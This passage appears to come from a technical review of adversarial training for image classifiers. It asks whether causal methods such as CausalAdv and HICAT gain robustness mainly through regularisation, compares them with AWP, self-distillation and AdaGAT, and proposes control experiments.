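Regularisation, meaning anything that stops a network from fitting its training data too closely, has a lot of room to improve adversarial training. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, and it reached 84% robust accuracy on training images but only 43% on test images. They report that with ordinary training, the gap between training and test accuracy on unperturbed images is always below ten points.

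The components of the causal losses could all narrow this gap even without their causal motivation. CausalAdv adds a second classifier, which makes the shared layers serve two tasks, and noise, which blurs the features. HICAT adds a consistency penalty, which limits how far predictions can move between copies of an image. CausalAdv's style head can also use at least 502 of the 512 directions in the representation (98%), so it is close to a second, noisy label head on the whole representation, which would be a reasonable regulariser without a causal graph.

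If this explanation is right, methods with no causal premise should produce gains of similar size, and several do.

**Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP)** minimises the loss under the worst small change $v$ to the weights $\theta$:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|v_l\| \le \gamma \|\theta_l\|} \; \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta + v,\, x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i),$$

where $l$ runs over the layers. Before each update, the training program moves the weights slightly in the direction that most increases the loss on the current batch. It computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. With $\gamma = 0.005$, each layer moves by at most half a percent of its size. The aim is a set of weights around which the loss is flat, and the extra step adds about 8% to the training time.

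**Self-distillation** softens the labels by training a new network on a mixture of the original label and the probabilities predicted by an earlier, adversarially trained network. If the earlier network gives the correct class 60% and the mixture is half and half, the new target for that class is 80%. In *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening* (2021), Chen, Zhang and colleagues combined self-distillation with averaging the weights over the course of training. They reported gains of 0.2 to 2.0 points in robust accuracy and 3.7 to 6.7 points in clean accuracy across several datasets.

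*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) tested self-distillation alone under AutoAttack, first with the settings Chen's team suggested and then with settings chosen automatically on validation data. Like CausalAdv, it starts from the premise that an attack changes an image's label distribution. But it concludes that attacked images need softer labels, and it has no style variable.

**Guided training** uses a second network as a guide. In learnable boundary guided adversarial training (LBGAT), a small guide network learns from clean images, and the main network learns to match the guide's logits for those images when given attacked versions of them. *AdaGAT* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) adds a term that pulls the guide towards the main network, so that the guide doesn't get too far ahead of it.

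This table gives accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Method | Network | Baseline | With the method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalAdv-M | WideResNet-34-10 | standard, 49.6% | 51.6% | +2.0 |
| CausalAdv-T | WideResNet-34-10 | TRADES, 52.5% | 54.1% | +1.6 |
| HICAT | ResNet-18 | standard, 48.2% | 50.3% | +2.0 |
| AWP | WideResNet-34-10 | standard, 52.6% | 54.0% | +1.4 |
| AWP | WideResNet-34-10 | TRADES, 53.1% | 56.2% | +3.1 |
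| Self-distillation, fixed settings | ResNet-18 | standard, 47.4% | 48.8% | +1.4 |
| Self-distillation, automatic settings | ResNet-18 | standard, 47.4% | 49.1% | +1.7 |
| AdaGAT | WideResNet-34-10 | standard, 51.7% | 53.9% | +2.2 |
| AdaGAT | WideResNet-34-10 | LBGAT, 52.2% | 53.9% | +1.6 |

The gains from the causal methods are well within the range of the other gains. The comparison is rough, because the baselines differ by up to three points on the same architecture. The AWP baselines may also be mismatched, since Wu, Xia and Wang compare their AutoAttack results with the public leaderboard. But their gain over TRADES is nearly the same under a 100-step attack with the C&W loss (2.9 points), so a mismatch probably isn't the main cause of the gain. AdaGAT leads TRADES by only 0.5 points, and Liu and colleagues don't report its clean accuracy, so it may gain robustness only by losing clean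 accuracy.

Slower robust overfitting isn't evidence for the style term either, because methods without one also reduce overfitting. CausalAdv-M roughly halves the late drop in robustness on CIFAR-10 with the small network, but self-distillation with automatic settings reduces it from 5.9 points to 0.3. AWP raises accuracy under 20-step PGD at the last checkpoint from 44.4% to 54.7%.

### Where the regularisation account falls short

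Not every extra term would have worked. Wu, Xia and Wang also tried two penalties on large weights and two kinds of data augmentation, using the best settings that Rice and colleagues had found. None of them beat standard adversarial training with early stopping. AWP did, raising the best checkpoint's accuracy under PGD from 52.8% to 55.4%. CausalAdv also beats an early-stopped baseline in its own experiments, which several familiar regularisers failed to do in Wu, Xia and Wang's tests.

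Slower overfitting does not fully explain every method's gain. On CIFAR-100, CausalAdv-M overfits more than its baseline but is still more robust at its best checkpoint. Less overfitting alone therefore can't explain its gain, but regularisation in some other form still could. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) found that weight averaging improves robustness even when extra data have removed robust overfitting. The reason for AWP's gain is disputed. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) attributes it mainly to less overfitting, which fits the ten-point gain at the last checkpoint better than the 2.6-point gain at the best one.

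Combining a style term with AWP could help show whether the style term works by limiting overfitting. If both methods work that way, the style term should improve a network that already uses AWP much less than one that doesn't. DIAL's domain head improved TRADES with AWP almost as much as it improved TRADES alone, so the domain head and AWP seem to do different things. DIAL makes no claim about style, but the same experiment would be useful for CausalAdv.

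### Robust networks can rely more on style

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) argue in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that a network can rely more on style as it becomes more adversarially robust. If adversarial vulnerability comes from reliance on style, the network should instead rely on style less.

They analyse a linear model whose input has core features, which determine the label, and spurious features, which are only correlated with the core ones. In causal terms the spurious features act as style, although here, unlike in CausalAdv's graph, style predicts the label before anyone conditions on the image. The model predicts $\langle X, \theta\rangle$, and an attacker may change $X$ by at most $\epsilon$ in some norm $p$. The worst permitted change moves the prediction away from the label by $\epsilon\|\theta\|_q$, where $\tfrac1p +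 \tfrac1q = 1$. For Gaussian data, the expected adversarial loss is then

$$\Big(1-\tfrac{2}{\pi}\Big)\sigma_\theta^2 + \Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sigma_\theta + \epsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\Big)^2,$$

where $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the mean squared error on clean data. As $\epsilon$ grows, a small $\|\theta\|_q$ becomes worth more, even at some cost in clean error. The model can often make it smaller by spreading its weight over spurious features.

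Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature are both almost perfect copies of the label. Putting a weight of 1 on the core feature or a weight of ½ on each gives nearly the same clean predictions. If the spurious feature is three times as large, a weight of ⅓ on it alone does too. The largest shift that an attacker can cause depends on the norm:

| Limit on the attack | Core feature only | Half on each | Spurious feature at triple scale |
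|---|---|---|---|
| Total change ($\ell_1$) | $\epsilon$ | $0.5\,\epsilon$ | $0.33\,\epsilon$ |
| Euclidean length ($\ell_2$) | $\epsilon$ | $0.71\,\epsilon$ | $0.33\,\epsilon$ |
| Change per feature ($\ell_\infty$) | $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$ | $0.33\,\epsilon$ |

Under the first two limits, splitting the weight across features helps because the attacker has to divide the perturbation budget among them. Under a per-feature limit, the attacker can change every feature by the full amount allowed, so spurious features help only if they are larger in scale than the core ones.

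In simulations with two core and three spurious features, reliance on the spurious features grew with the perturbation budget under $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$. Under $\ell_\infty$, it grew only after the team scaled up the spurious features. When the team then disrupted the correlation between core and spurious features, a model trained on all five was consistently more vulnerable than one trained only on the core features.

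The usual 8/255 budget is a per-pixel limit, so the theory's predictions for this budget depend on scale. Adversarial training might therefore favour a background cue such as grass, which the attacker can't easily remove.

Results on real networks are less uniform than the theory predicts. Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 robust networks, covering two residual architectures trained on ImageNet with five $\ell_2$ and five $\ell_\infty$ budgets each. One test measures how much accuracy drops when an object is pasted onto a random background instead of one from its own class. The drop was larger than for ordinary training in nine of the ten $\ell_2$ networks but in only five of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks. For the larger architecture with the largest $\ell_2$ budget, the relative drop was 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for ordinary training.

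On Waterbirds, where 95% of the training images show land birds on land or water birds on water, all ten $\ell_2$ networks and six of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks lost more accuracy than the ordinary ones when the background didn't match the bird. Another test adds noise to the object or to its surroundings and compares the damage. Both kinds of training lowered sensitivity to the object on a ten-class task, but only $\ell_2$ training did so on full ImageNet. In some other tests on a wider network, $\ell_\infty$ training seemed to reduce reliance on the background, which the team says its theory doesn't explain.

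There is good evidence that adversarial training under a Euclidean limit increases reliance on backgrounds. Under the per-pixel limit that most causal methods use, five or six networks out of ten showed this increase, which is close to chance. The results do rule out the assumption that robustness reliably brings style invariance.

Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't refute CausalAdv's explanation of vulnerability, because different spurious features may be involved. A network could stop using faint style cues that an attacker can flip and rely more on bold ones such as backgrounds. The single variable $S$ in CausalAdv's graph can't represent this shift from one part of style to another.

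### Experiments with a known style

Researchers who add the style to the images don't have to estimate it. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images so that most images in five of the classes were redder and most in the other five were greener. They trained a ResNet-18 without attacks at several strengths of this correlation, then attacked it on test images tinted with the same correlation. A stronger correlation raised accuracy both on clean images and under attack, and the gain under attack was up to four times the gain on clean images. Making images brighter or darker instead of tinting them produced the same pattern of results.

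The size of the tint probably explains this. It raised one colour channel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 64/255. That is eight times the usual attack budget of 8/255, so an attacker could hardly weaken the tint, and a network that uses it can narrow ten classes down to five. The test shows that reliance on style can increase measured robustness as long as the tint stays correlated with the class. It doesn't measure how the same networks would perform with the tints swapped.

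A follow-up used real backgrounds and adversarially trained networks. The team fine-tuned and tested each network once on objects with backgrounds from their own class and once on objects with random backgrounds. Every network was more accurate with matching backgrounds, and the advantage was nearly always larger under attack than on clean images.

This makes the gains of DHAT and HICAT harder to interpret. A network that loses a useful background cue should, if anything, score lower under AutoAttack, yet DHAT subtracts the background and still beats UIAT. Perhaps losing the cue makes the network learn the object better, or perhaps the subtraction acts as a regulariser. The AutoAttack score doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

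Tang and colleagues' results on toy images suggest the opposite, since attacks there mostly changed the coloured blocks that merely correlated with the class. In CausalDiff's pilot study on artificial data, separating style from content also helped, at least against PGD. Scale may explain why these results differ from those on the tinted images, because a style cue makes a model less robust if the attacker can flip it but otherwise helps.

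An experiment could check this by varying the tint from, say, 2/255 to 64/255 and penalising any change in prediction when the tint changes. If the style account is right, the penalty should raise robust accuracy at 8/255 when the tint is faint. When the tint is strong, the penalty should lower robust accuracy on images with the usual tints and raise accuracy on images with swapped tints. If the penalty is only a regulariser, the gain in robust accuracy should be roughly the same at every tint strength. The experiment could also compare adversarial training with and without the penalty.

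### What a causal account could still offer

Proponents can reply that a theory is useful if it leads to good methods, even when part of the benefit turns out to be regularisation. Luo and colleagues observe that most work on improving adversarial training focuses on smooth losses or better features and seldom on the background. Someone working only from those ideas might not have tried HICAT's correction. Zhang and colleagues were surprised to find that their causal derivation led to something close to standard adversarial training and TRADES. That connection supports the theory, but only modestly, because both methods already existed.

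This reply is fair, but it changes the claim. If causal reasoning is defended as a source of ideas, we should compare a causal method with every other regulariser on results and compute. That includes AWP, which adds little computation and works with several kinds of adversarial training.

The causal account would have stronger support if it correctly predicted which images benefit. CausalAdv helped most on images whose style-conditioned prediction changed most under attack, but that measure partly reflects how successful the attack was. For a cleaner test with HICAT, researchers could measure how much each class depends on its background before adversarial training starts, using many more than 50 images per class. After training, they could check whether HICAT helps most on classes with misleading backgrounds. Neither AWP nor self-distillation gives any reason to expect this pattern, so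 finding it would be evidence for the causal account.

### The missing controls

AWP has been tested with the kind of control that the causal losses need. Wu, Xia and Wang replaced the worst-case weight perturbation with a random one and tested sizes from 0.0001 to 2 times that of the weights. Random perturbations barely helped at sizes up to 0.3 and did harm from 0.6, whereas worst-case perturbations helped between 0.001 and 0.01. The gain therefore depends on the direction of the perturbation and isn't explained by noise in the weights.

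The equivalent control for CausalAdv, replacing its style directions with a random subspace of the same size, would change very little because any two 502-dimensional subspaces of a 512-dimensional space share at least 492 dimensions. Even ten random directions would lie almost entirely in the part that CausalAdv counts as style. A sharper control would compare an extra head that gets the ten content directions used by the label head with one that gets ten style directions, with the same noise in both cases. If the content directions help just as much, separating style from content isn't responsible for the gain.

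Shuffling styles between images also needs care, because in CausalAdv, swapping the style estimates of two images with the same label, such as two ships, leaves the total loss unchanged. The style term therefore can't depend on which style belongs to which image within a class. Swapping estimates between classes would instead test whether the extra head helps because its input carries information about the label.

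Shuffling is more informative for HICAT. The program could subtract the background logits of a different image, or cover a random region the size of the object. The rest of the loss would stay the same, so the difference in robust accuracy would measure what the correct background contributes.

The method and its controls should also be tuned over the same number of settings. Suppose five settings of a new loss are equally good and their results vary with a standard deviation of 0.54 points, as in the small residual network trained three times. The best of the five will on average look about 0.6 points better than it is. That inflation is a third or more of a typical causal gain, and a baseline with a single setting doesn't get it. Rerunning the chosen setting with new seeds would remove it.

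The difference between a style loss and a good control will probably be smaller than the gain over plain adversarial training, so detecting it would take more runs. With the same standard deviation, about six runs of each version would usually be enough to detect a difference of one point, but a difference of half a point would take about twenty.
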